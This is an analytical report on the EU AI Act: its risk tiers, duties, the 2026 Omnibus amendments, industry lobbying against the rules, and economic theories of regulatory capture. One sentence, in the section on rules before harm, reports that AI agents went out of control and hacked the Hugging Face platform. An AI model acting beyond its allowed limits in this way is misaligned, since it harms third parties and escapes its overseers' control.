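# Industry claims that European AI regulation is excessive: the evidence on costs and on lobbying

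## What the European AI rules require and when they apply

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last of which falls in 2030. The heaviest duties for ordinary firms have not started yet. The Act covers firms that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and organisations in the EU that use AI in their work. Companies and trade associations argue that it costs too much and holds Europe back. Their critics answer that many of the people saying so would profit from lighter rules.

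### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend the proposal, negotiate a common version and adopt it. With each major proposal, the Commission publishes an impact assessment that compares several options, including doing nothing, and estimates what each would cost and achieve. Parliament and the Council are not required to update these estimates when they change the proposal. This matters for the AI Act because lawmakers added its chapter on models like the ones behind ChatGPT during the negotiations, after the Commission's 2021 proposal.

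The legislative process took a little over three years. The Commission made its proposal in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its negotiating position in December 2022, Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, and the two reached a deal in December 2023. The final votes followed in March and May 2024.

The law that amended the Act was passed much faster than the Act itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Parliament approved its AI part, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026, and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

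### Four tiers

The Act sorts AI into tiers by use, so the same model can fall into different tiers. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an archive copy of the 2024 text, defines two roles that recur throughout. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses one.

The Act bans nine practices, some with narrow exceptions. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists them, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading the emotions of employees or pupils. The newest ban covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

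High-risk systems come next, and a system can land there by two routes:

- It does a job on the list in the Act's Annex III. Sorting CVs, scoring exams, rating people's creditworthiness and identifying people by their faces are all on it, as are certain tasks in policing, border control and the courts. These are the "stand-alone" systems.
- It works as a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the EU product-safety laws in Annex I (medical devices, toys and lifts, for instance), and that law already demands an outside check of the product.

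An Annex III system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task, but its provider must document the reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile individuals can't use this exemption. The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk category for products, so features that serve only convenience or efficiency no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger someone. It removed AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope too, leaving the Commission to write equivalent requirements under the machinery law.

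The third tier requires transparency. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is reading their emotions.

Everything else, from spam filters to video games, carries almost no duties. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but since July 2026 they no longer have to guarantee any particular level of it. The Act does not cover military or national-security uses, purely personal use, or AI made solely for scientific research. It also exempts free and open-source systems unless they fall into one of the top three tiers.

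### What high-risk status demands

Most of the work falls on the provider. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, sets out the requirements for the system itself, and Article 16 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, adds the provider's organisational duties. Put together, a provider must:

- run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use;
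- train and test on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and check them for bias;
- write technical documentation, and build the system so that it logs its own operation;
- give deployers usable instructions, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and step in;
- reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- keep a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and complaints;
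- put the system through a conformity assessment, add the CE mark familiar from toys and electronics, and, for most stand-alone systems, register it in an EU database;
- monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities.

Deployers have fewer duties than providers. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires them to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's performance, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Anyone who uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people. Public bodies, and private firms in a few fields such as lending, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

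### Assessment, standards and codes

Providers of most stand-alone systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, checking their own documentation and procedures against the requirements and signing a declaration. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can require assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor approved by national authorities. AI inside a product goes through the procedure that the product's own safety law prescribes, with the AI requirements added.

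Lawmakers left what counts as "appropriate" accuracy to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes the reference of such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a firm that follows it complies with the requirements that the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

These standards were not ready for the original start date of August 2026. Without them, a firm has to interpret open-ended legal wording itself, probably with lawyers, and may have to redo the work when the standard arrives. A missing standard can also rule out the cheaper procedure. A maker of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's fallback for them. Similarly, a manufacturer whose product law lets it skip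 the outside check keeps that option only if such standards or specifications cover all the AI requirements.

Lawmakers have accepted this complaint. In the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they wrote that late standards and late national arrangements had produced a compliance burden "heavier than expected". But the amendment left the core requirements for high-risk systems largely unchanged. The Act also gave the Commission until February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but these were still in draft that July, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, by the law firm Paul Weiss.

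Codes of practice are voluntary, and following one brings no presumption of conformity. But where the Commission has judged a code adequate, signatories can use it to show that they meet their duties, while other firms must show this another way. One code, published in July 2025, covers general-purpose models. Another covers the marking of AI-generated content, and more than 180 organisations had signed it by August 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

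### General-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train it.

Providers of the most capable models have additional duties because the Act treats these models as posing "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must test the models (including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Few companies train models on that scale, so these rules will affect most firms in Europe only as customers.

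### Two firms

Suppose a firm of thirty people sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and ranking applicants means profiling them, so the firm can't claim an exemption from the high-risk tier. It must meet all the provider obligations listed above, but it can assess its own compliance without a notified body. If it built the software on another company's general-purpose model, the two companies need a written agreement on the information and technical access the supplier will provide. Each employer that buys the software becomes a deployer, and must tell applicants about the system and have someone competent oversee it. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the system played in the decision.

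None of these requirements apply to the firm until 2 December 2027. A version already on the market by then can stay there without meeting them until the firm significantly changes its design. This exemption may be short for software that changes every few months.

An estate agency whose staff draft emails with a chatbot is the deployer of a system that isn't high-risk. It should help its staff understand the tool, but has almost no other duties for ordinary correspondence. The chatbot's provider is responsible for marking the output, and whoever trained the underlying model is responsible for documenting it. If the agency asks the chatbot to rank job applicants by their CVs, that is a high-risk use, and a firm that uses a general tool this way can take on the duties of a provider.

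### Fines and relief for small firms

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, roughly firms with under 250 staff), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A group with €10 billion in turnover that neglects a provider's duties therefore risks a fine of up to €300 million, and a firm with €4 million in turnover risks up to €120,000. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", firms with under 750 staff, except for banned practices. For providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* text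 sets the limit at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with no lower limit for smaller firms.

Small providers must still meet the high-risk requirements, but they can do so in simpler ways. SMEs and small mid-caps may use a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies must accept, and may scale their quality system to their size. SMEs with no partner or linked companies may simplify parts of that system further. Small firms also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms develop and test systems under an authority's supervision before selling them.

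### The timetable in December 2026

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; AI literacy | Literacy duty softened in July 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | None on the date |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement for general-purpose models | Extra time for marking by generators already on the market |
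| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban; marking by those older generators | Both dates new |
| 2 August 2027 | National sandboxes; duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | Sandboxes postponed by a year |
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in products (Annex I) | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |
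| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | None on the date |

The duties on providers of general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, the Commission department that does this work, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who has represented model providers in their dealings with the office, describes its approach before August as very cooperative.

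National authorities will do most of the enforcement against ordinary firms, and many governments have been slow to set them up. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, although this was due in August 2025. The applicant-ranking firm would answer to one of these authorities, but in much of the EU it may not have been clear in spring 2026 which one.

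### The neighbouring laws

Complaints about European AI regulation often also cover four other laws. Three are regulations, which bind firms directly, and the fourth, the ePrivacy Directive, works through national legislation.

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data, including data for training or running AI.
- The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications and is the source of Europe's cookie banners.
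- The Digital Services Act sets duties for online platforms on illegal content and transparency, with stricter ones for the largest platforms and search engines.
- The Digital Markets Act restricts how a few very large "gatekeeper" companies may treat their rivals and business users.

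## The claim that the rules are excessive, and who makes it

A company that calls a rule excessive may mean that the rule costs more than it is worth. It may also make the milder claim that a better-designed rule would protect people just as well for less money. The two claims need different evidence.

The amount a rule costs firms doesn't show whether it is excessive. Suppose a safety rule costs firms €100 million a year and prevents €300 million of damage. The rule is worth having, but if one inspection instead of two would prevent the same damage for €60 million, it wastes €40 million a year and firms have good reason to complain. If a rule with the same cost prevents only €30 million of damage, and nobody can find a cheaper way to prevent it, the rule wastes nothing in this sense, but lawmakers should probably still drop it.

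Someone who argues that a rule isn't worth its cost has to estimate the harm it prevents. This is hard for the AI Act, because protection from a biased recruitment program has no market price. Calling a rule wasteful is a different claim, which requires describing a cheaper version and showing that it protects people as well. Showing this would be a reason to redraft the rule, but not to repeal it.

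Industry groups make both complaints, often in the same document. The Federation of German Industries (BDI, 2025) complained mostly of waste in its July proposals to the Commission. It wanted the Act simplified, though not by "reducing the rights of natural persons". Meta (2025) went further when it wrote to the Commission that October. Under the heading "High Cost, Low Impact, and No Real Risk Reduction", it argued for removing the rules for general-purpose models altogether.

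### The July 2025 letter

The best-known industry demand is an open letter of 3 July 2025 to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and three of her commissioners, with the subject line "Stop the Clock". According to Verdict (2025), the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies, organised it. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counts 46 heads of companies and associations among the signatories, while RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50 names. That list includes Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, the bank BNP Paribas, the insurer Axa, the French model developer Mistral, the jigsaw puzzle maker Ravensburger and the sugar producer Südzucker.

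The signatories asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties, then due in August 2026, and the duties for general-purpose models, then less than a month away (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). They complained that "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex" EU rules had upset the balance between regulation and innovation, and they wanted to give the Commission time to simplify them. They did not object to the Act's aims.

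This is a complaint about waste and timing. A pause alone does nothing about waste, because it spares firms the expense and leaves people without the protection for two years, after which the same rules apply. The signatories did tie the pause to a commitment to simplify, so the merit of their proposal depends on what the Commission would have done in the meantime.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded on the narrower question of timing. He told Kroet that officials were considering the end of 2025 as the date for the code of practice on general-purpose models to take effect, well before enforcement began in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

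Before this letter, lobbying against the Act had come mainly from large American technology companies, heise online noted, although more than 150 managers of European firms had signed an appeal two years earlier. A few days before the chief executives published their letter, more than 30 founders and investors in European start-ups had published one too. Its signatories included the video-generation firm Synthesia, the coding start-up Lovable and the scooter company Voi, according to BeBeez.

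### Cost, missing standards and double regulation

The simplest complaint is about direct cost. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who runs DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association for digital industries, made it in March 2026 in *The Parliament Magazine*, in an article titled *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). Her typical example is a firm of 50 people that makes an AI tool for machinery or medical devices. She says it pays several hundred thousand euros before it sells anything, then more every year, and loses up to 40% of its profit.

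Researchers could test claims about compliance costs using invoices and time sheets from firms that had completed the whole procedure, after subtracting the cost of testing and documentation that a careful firm would do anyway. Few such records can exist yet, because the high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so the figures now in circulation are forecasts. Even perfect records would not show whether the spending was worthwhile or whether a cheaper rule could have done the same job.

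Complaints about unclear rules are easier to check. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), a consultation response on behalf of AI start-ups, estimated that implementing harmonised standards takes 12 months or more. The standards were then unlikely to be ready much before the duties began. *Digital simplification package* (2025), from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, cited internal estimates from the drafting committee that the full set might not exist before December 2026. It proposed that each requirement should automatically apply only 12 months after the standard for it was published. The timing can be checked against the dates, and lawmakers have already conceded that the standards were late.

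It is less certain that late standards are the main problem. Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act's negotiation in the European Parliament, points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary and firms can show compliance in other ways. The law can't work without national authorities, and many governments hadn't set those up. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), digital-rights groups argue that industry has heavily influenced the drafting of the standards and so bears much of the responsibility for the delay.

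In its paper, DIGITALEUROPE also proposes deleting the Commission's power to write common specifications, because it thinks this stopgap discourages firms from investing in harmonised standards. It concedes in a footnote that going without common specifications can increase the compliance burden. A firm that cared only about certainty at low cost would presumably want to keep them. The demand is at least partly about who writes the rules, since companies help draft harmonised standards, while the Commission adopts common specifications itself.

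Makers of machines and medical devices, who already answer to product-safety laws, have the strongest complaint about overlap. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), 48 associations objected to a "double or even triple layer of regulation". They asked lawmakers to move these products to the part of Annex I where AI requirements apply only through each product's own law, as they already do for cars and aircraft. BDI added that these products pose some of the lowest risks to fundamental rights of anything the Act covers, yet face some of its heaviest duties. Manufacturers also face a queue for approval. DIGITALEUROPE reported in 2025 that only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to apply for the right to assess AI as well.

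Data law overlaps too. The European AI Forum's example is a firm that has to write a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR while the Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for largely the same risks. (Only certain deployers owe the second one, so many start-ups that just sell software would not have to write it.)

Someone could test the overlap by comparing the two sets of paperwork for one real product and marking everything in the AI file that the older law did not already require. If almost nothing is marked, the AI file is waste. Otherwise, the question is whether the additional requirements protect anyone. *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by AlgorithmWatch and other rights organisations, gives a reason to expect that some of them do. Machinery law deals with physical safety, but an AI system inside a machine can also set the pace of work, allocate tasks and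 monitor the operator.

### Uneven enforcement and small firms

Meta complained in October 2025 that some member states were each naming more than ten authorities to oversee the Act, which it said would lead to "administrative chaos". The European AI Forum has a similar concern about start-ups, which could face parallel investigations and conflicting guidance if they sell in several countries. It wants each firm to have a lead authority, as under the GDPR, with the Commission's AI Office coordinating.

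This complaint is unusual because its remedy would give Brussels more power, or at least divide power more clearly. Good evidence for it would be two authorities reaching different conclusions about the same product. No such evidence can exist for high-risk systems until the duties apply, so for now the argument rests on experience with the GDPR, where firms report differences between national regulators.

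The claim that the rules weigh most on small firms is plausible because much of the compliance work is the same whatever the size of the company. A start-up has no legal department, so its founders and engineers do the paperwork instead of building the product. The European AI Forum says preparation alone can cost tens of thousands of euros for a high-risk system, enough to shut small innovators out of regulated markets. That is far below Bonefeld-Dahl's estimate of several hundred thousand. The two estimates may not cover the same work, but the gap shows how imprecise they are.

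A proper test would compare cost as a share of turnover across firms of different sizes, and count how many small firms left the market or never entered it. It would also have to account for relief for small firms, such as simpler forms and lower fines.

### Lost projects and the abandoned camera

Bonefeld-Dahl warns that higher compliance costs could cut AI investment by 20%, but she gives no source for the figure. Meta told the Commission in March 2026 of long product delays, missing features and services it had never launched in Europe. In its earlier submission, the company had cited more than 70 listed firms that name the AI Act as a business risk in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those filings are weak evidence, because companies list many risks in them partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits.

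Withheld products are better evidence, since a company that keeps a product out of Europe gives up revenue. But the company also chooses what to withhold and what reason to give, and it may hope that disappointed customers will press lawmakers to relax the rules. Researchers would need launch dates for many products inside and outside the EU, and some way to tell whether the obstacle was the AI Act, the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act.

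Bonefeld-Dahl's article describes a manufacturer that kept losing production at night because animals set off its safety light barriers, the beams that stop a machine when something crosses them. The firm developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects and so cut the false alarms. It abandoned the project after going through the requirements: extended technical documentation, data protection impact assessments, evidence on bias, penetration testing, monitoring in use and the possible involvement of authorities.

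The camera in her story is a good example of what lawmakers had in mind when they put safety components in the high-risk tier. It controls whether a machine keeps running, and if it mistakes a crouching worker for a fox, somebody may lose an arm. It's still easy to see why she chose the story, since the camera isn't used to hire, police or score anyone and wildlife caused the trouble. Evidence on bias matters even for this device, because it may not recognise people equally well in dark clothing, or with dark skin, at night. The data protection assessment is a GDPR duty, so a firm that films its staff might well have to do one with or without the AI Act.

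Bonefeld-Dahl doesn't name the firm, its country or the year, or give the cost of the shutdowns or of compliance, so readers can't tell whether the requirements stopped a good project or a marginal one. The example shows that the Act can deter a firm, which few people would deny. To show waste, she would need to identify listed requirements that the firm could have skipped without putting the night shift at risk. Since the Omnibus, the same camera would probably fall under the machinery law instead.

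Her second example is weaker. Employees at one of Europe's largest carmakers use a platform to build 300 small AI apps a week, and she fears that each app could count as a new generative AI model and need its own documentation. But the Act distinguishes a model from an application that runs on one. DIGITALEUROPE's own 2025 paper expected the Commission to treat a modified model as new only if the modification used more than a threshold amount of computing power, and building an office app uses far less. BDI makes a stronger version of the argument. It objects that the Act treats software that one company makes for another in the same group like software for sale, and it proposes an exemption that would still leave recruitment and performance evaluation covered.

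### Rules before harm

Bonefeld-Dahl writes of machines and medical devices that "there's no evidence of harm to warrant tight oversight". Meta made a similar claim about general-purpose models in October 2025, saying that the systemic risks behind those rules had "not materialised". The company also complained, correctly, that no one had estimated what these late additions to the Act would cost, though no one had estimated their benefits either.

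Later events have weakened Meta's claim about risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in autumn 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where the EU was affected. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, cited a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had gone out of control. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety rules, but the Commission's questions are on record.

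None of this bears on Bonefeld-Dahl's claim, because a rogue software agent is not evidence about an X-ray machine. Supporting her claim would require a search of accident reports for machines and devices that contain AI. Part of that search would be possible today, because medical-device makers already have to report serious incidents to the authorities, but she doesn't cite any such search. A clean record would weaken the case for heavy duties in that sector, but it would not decide the matter, because few such products may have been in use for long and preventive rules are meant to act before injuries happen.

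Similar doubts come from outside industry. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology-policy blog Techdirt, argued in August 2026 that the duty to mark AI-generated text targets a threat that "never really materialized", and that the burden falls on people who use the tools properly.

### Who gains from what

All these speakers would profit from lighter rules, but not from the same ones.

| Group | Examples | Where the rules touch them | What lighter rules would bring |
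|---|---|---|---|
| US platform companies | Meta, Google | Duties for general-purpose models; data law on training | Freer use of Europeans' data, less disclosure |
| Model developers | Mistral, Black Forest Labs | Documentation, copyright policy, safety tests for the largest models | Lower fixed costs, fewer questions from authorities |
| European start-ups | Personio (HR software), Synthesia | Provider duties where the use is high-risk; marking of output | Cheaper entry to the market, easier fundraising |
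| Makers of machines and medical devices | Philips, Siemens | High-risk duties on top of product-safety approval | One approval procedure in place of two |
| Banks and insurers | BNP Paribas, Axa | Credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, both on the high-risk list | Later or lighter checks on decisions about customers |

The sharpest conflict is over general-purpose models. Meta wants lawmakers to drop the model rules and regulate systems instead, where it thinks risks may actually occur. Those systems come from firms that build models into lifts, scanners and HR software. BDI partly disagreed, warning against an "inappropriate shifting of responsibilities" from model providers to the firms that fine-tune and use their models. A machine maker that builds on another company's model needs to know how that model behaves, and the chapter Meta wants to remove requires the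 provider to tell it. But BDI also wanted to delay the model rules by two years and revise the thresholds for systemic risk.

Meta's requests reflect its products quite closely. The company, which sells smart glasses, asks for simpler battery rules for the sake of "AI wearables", in addition to its requests on the AI Act and the GDPR.

The groups behind the March 2026 statement also have different interests. Eurofinas, which represents consumer lenders, signed alongside the associations for medical technology and machine tools. The statement's main demand, moving products within Annex I, would not help lenders, because their credit-scoring software falls under Annex III. Lenders would benefit from the other demand, a quick separate law to postpone the deadlines.

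Industry also disagreed on how far and how fast to go. Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, refused to sign a letter asking for a delay because he thought it too timid, according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*. (Siemens Energy, which signed the July letter, is a separate company.) heise online's *Wake-up call from industry* reports that Busch and Christian Klein of SAP later signed an appeal for radical simplification of all digital rules. In March 2026 DIGITALEUROPE and its allies complained that the negotiations on the Omnibus were moving too fast to fix anything. Four weeks later, another group of associations called for a swift agreement in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). By July, companies and trade bodies had told Politico that the EU's whole simplification drive was too slow and complicated, according to Stan's *Europe's red-tape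 bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026).

Smaller firms are also divided. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* praises the Act as a sign of Europe's commitment to responsible development and asks only for a delay to the high-risk duties until the standards exist. Some of those who wanted a pause in 2025 have since turned to funding. The chief executives of ElevenLabs, which signed the July letter, and Lovable joined a November 2026 call for a dedicated AI share of the EU's next long-term budget, according to Euronews' *Europe’s AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026).

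### Critics with nothing to sell

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo has no evident commercial stake in the Act but criticises much of it. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act's faults lie in its design, so postponing the dates mostly gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain". She objects to standards that have to serve hospitals, police forces and schools alike, because wording that works for one may mean little to another. She also doubts that there are enough qualified notified bodies to run combined assessments. In her view, the computing threshold for systemic risk looks precise, but few developers outside the leading labs can say with confidence whether a model crosses it. Meta also attacks this threshold, arguing that computing power is hard to measure and a poor guide to danger.

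Raposo is equally critical of the regulatory sandboxes. A firm that takes part in good faith avoids fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes and gets no tax relief, so she expects few firms to volunteer.

Her objections are almost all about waste, and she agrees with the companies on several points, including missing standards, overlapping assessments and an advantage for whoever has the most lawyers. But she thinks delay, their favourite remedy, solves little. Her analysis is valuable because she found the same defects without having a product to sell, but it is a reading of the law, with no cost data and no estimate of the harm that the Act prevents. The Good Lobby (2026), a non-profit, has voiced a similar worry, that the rules may be becoming too complicated to work as intended and that the Omnibus may have made this worse.

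### Simpler or weaker

Consumer and rights groups think many companies want less protection and call it simplification. The European consumer organisation BEUC and more than 40 other associations were behind a July 2025 letter published by EDRi, according to Stieffatre's report for Agence Europe. They argued that even limited changes would roll back fundamental rights and reduce legal certainty. In Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, 127 organisations, including trade unions, described the Commission's "technical streamlining" as a covert attempt to dismantle protections. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2026) argues in a letter that deregulation could leave the largest technology companies with more control over digital markets, which is the opposite of what small firms are asking for.

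AlgorithmWatch and its partners object to the process as much as to the content, because lawmakers reopened the Act before its main duties had applied. The groups argue that if this becomes normal, powerful companies can treat the years between adoption and application as a second chance to weaken any rule they dislike.

Many of these groups campaigned for the protections in the Act and would find it hard to welcome any cut to them. So it makes more sense to consider each demand separately and ask whether anyone outside the company would lose something.

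Some of the demands are reasonable. The European AI Forum proposes a single report for an incident that several laws cover, and one impact assessment that satisfies both the GDPR and the AI Act. If the merged versions contain everything the separate ones did, nobody is worse off. Other demands would clearly reduce oversight. DIGITALEUROPE wants to abolish the register of high-risk systems and bar authorities from access to source code. It has plausible concerns that attackers could use a database of sensitive systems and that authorities may not be able to keep the code safe. But inspectors may know less about a system if they can't read its code, and without the register, journalists and rejected applicants couldn't look up these systems.

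DIGITALEUROPE and the European AI Forum both want to end the registration of systems that are on the Annex III list but that their own providers have judged not to be high-risk. This demand is the hardest to classify, because companies see registration as a form about a product that isn't high-risk, while AlgorithmWatch sees it as almost the only public record of a decision that the company made by itself, in its own favour.

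## What economic theory says about firms' views of regulation

A firm's view of a rule depends on what the rule costs the firm and what it costs its rivals. Economists have studied both since the 1960s, mostly with railways, oil refineries and liquor laws in mind. Their theories help in judging how much weight to give a company's complaint about the AI Act, though they can't establish whether the Act is excessive.

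### Concentrated and diffuse interests

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year a rule costs 20 companies €5 million each and spares 100 million people €2 of harm each. The rule is worth having, because it prevents €200 million of harm at a cost of €100 million. But any of the companies would be willing to spend €1 million on lobbyists to remove it, while few people would write to their MEP over €2. Anyone who did write would share the benefit with millions who hadn't, which economists call the free-rider problem. The companies have this problem too, but because there are only 20 of them, they can easily see who hasn't paid.

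In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler explained regulation as a trade between industries, which want the state's power to coerce, and politicians, who need votes and money. His best-known conclusion is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". ProMarket (2021) traces one part of his argument, that compact producer groups have an advantage, directly to Olson.

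Stigler thought that industries would usually rather have a barrier against new competitors than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. His best evidence concerns trucks, which in the early 1930s were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck that served two or more railway stations to a load of 7,000 pounds, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one and so didn't compete with the trains. Across the 48 states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were longer and where the roads were better. His second test, on the licensing of workers such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results, and more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

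Later writers kept Stigler's theory but softened its conclusion. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman holds that even a useful rule can favour large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Big drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small ones, and many small American banks closed under the safety rules that followed the financial crisis.

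Peltzman's version of the theory fits the AI Act better than Stigler's, because it's hard to argue that industry acquired a law that so many firms want to pause. The Act could protect people and still favour the firms with the largest legal departments. But Stigler also noticed that small firms can gain from regulation because they count for more in politics than in the market. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest got 3.8%. The AI Act's lower fines and simpler forms for small firms look like a similar concession.

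### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this happens. They imagined a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. A new requirement makes it more expensive for the small firms to produce each extra unit, so they produce less and the price goes up. If the dominant firm keeps its output constant, it gains whenever the price rises by more than its own average cost. The size of the price rise is:

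price rise = rise in the small firms' cost per extra unit × 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × η))

Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and η measures how strongly the small firms expand when it does.

With invented values of 60% for σ, 0.5 for ε and 2 for η, a rule that adds €10 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by about €6.15. If the rule adds €4 to the dominant firm's average cost, the firm earns about €2 more on every unit. If it adds €8, the firm loses. If customers leave easily (say ε is 5), the price rises by only €1.38, and almost any rule would hurt the dominant firm as well. This case is probably common in AI. For example, an employer who finds recruitment software too expensive can go back to reading CVs.

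Salop and Scheffman write that mandatory product standards can shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. The dominant firm also doesn't have to lose money first, as it would if it undercut competitors on price.

But the formula only covers costs that rise with output. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on these variable costs. A conformity assessment costs much the same whether the provider sells ten licences or ten thousand, so it doesn't make the next licence more expensive to supply. A fixed cost like this helps a large firm mainly by pushing small rivals out or keeping new ones from entering, which is one reason economists looked for rising market concentration after the GDPR.

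### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government body that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics and save industry a lot of money. Instead he found that many regulators already knew their economics and that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds and argue for them publicly, while bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal alcohol when legal sellers are closed.

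Yandle's theory is useful because it doesn't assume that anyone is lying. The Baptists sincerely support Sunday closing, which may even be good policy. The theory also applies to deregulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) draws on a later regulatory economist's experience in several US administrations to apply it to a period of deregulation, and finds that the winning moral arguments change with the government in power. In Europe, the founder who says the AI Act will stop her from hiring may be the Baptist for a platform company that wants freer use of personal data. On the other side, rights groups that defend the rules for general-purpose models have an ally in machine makers, who benefit when model providers must document what they sell.

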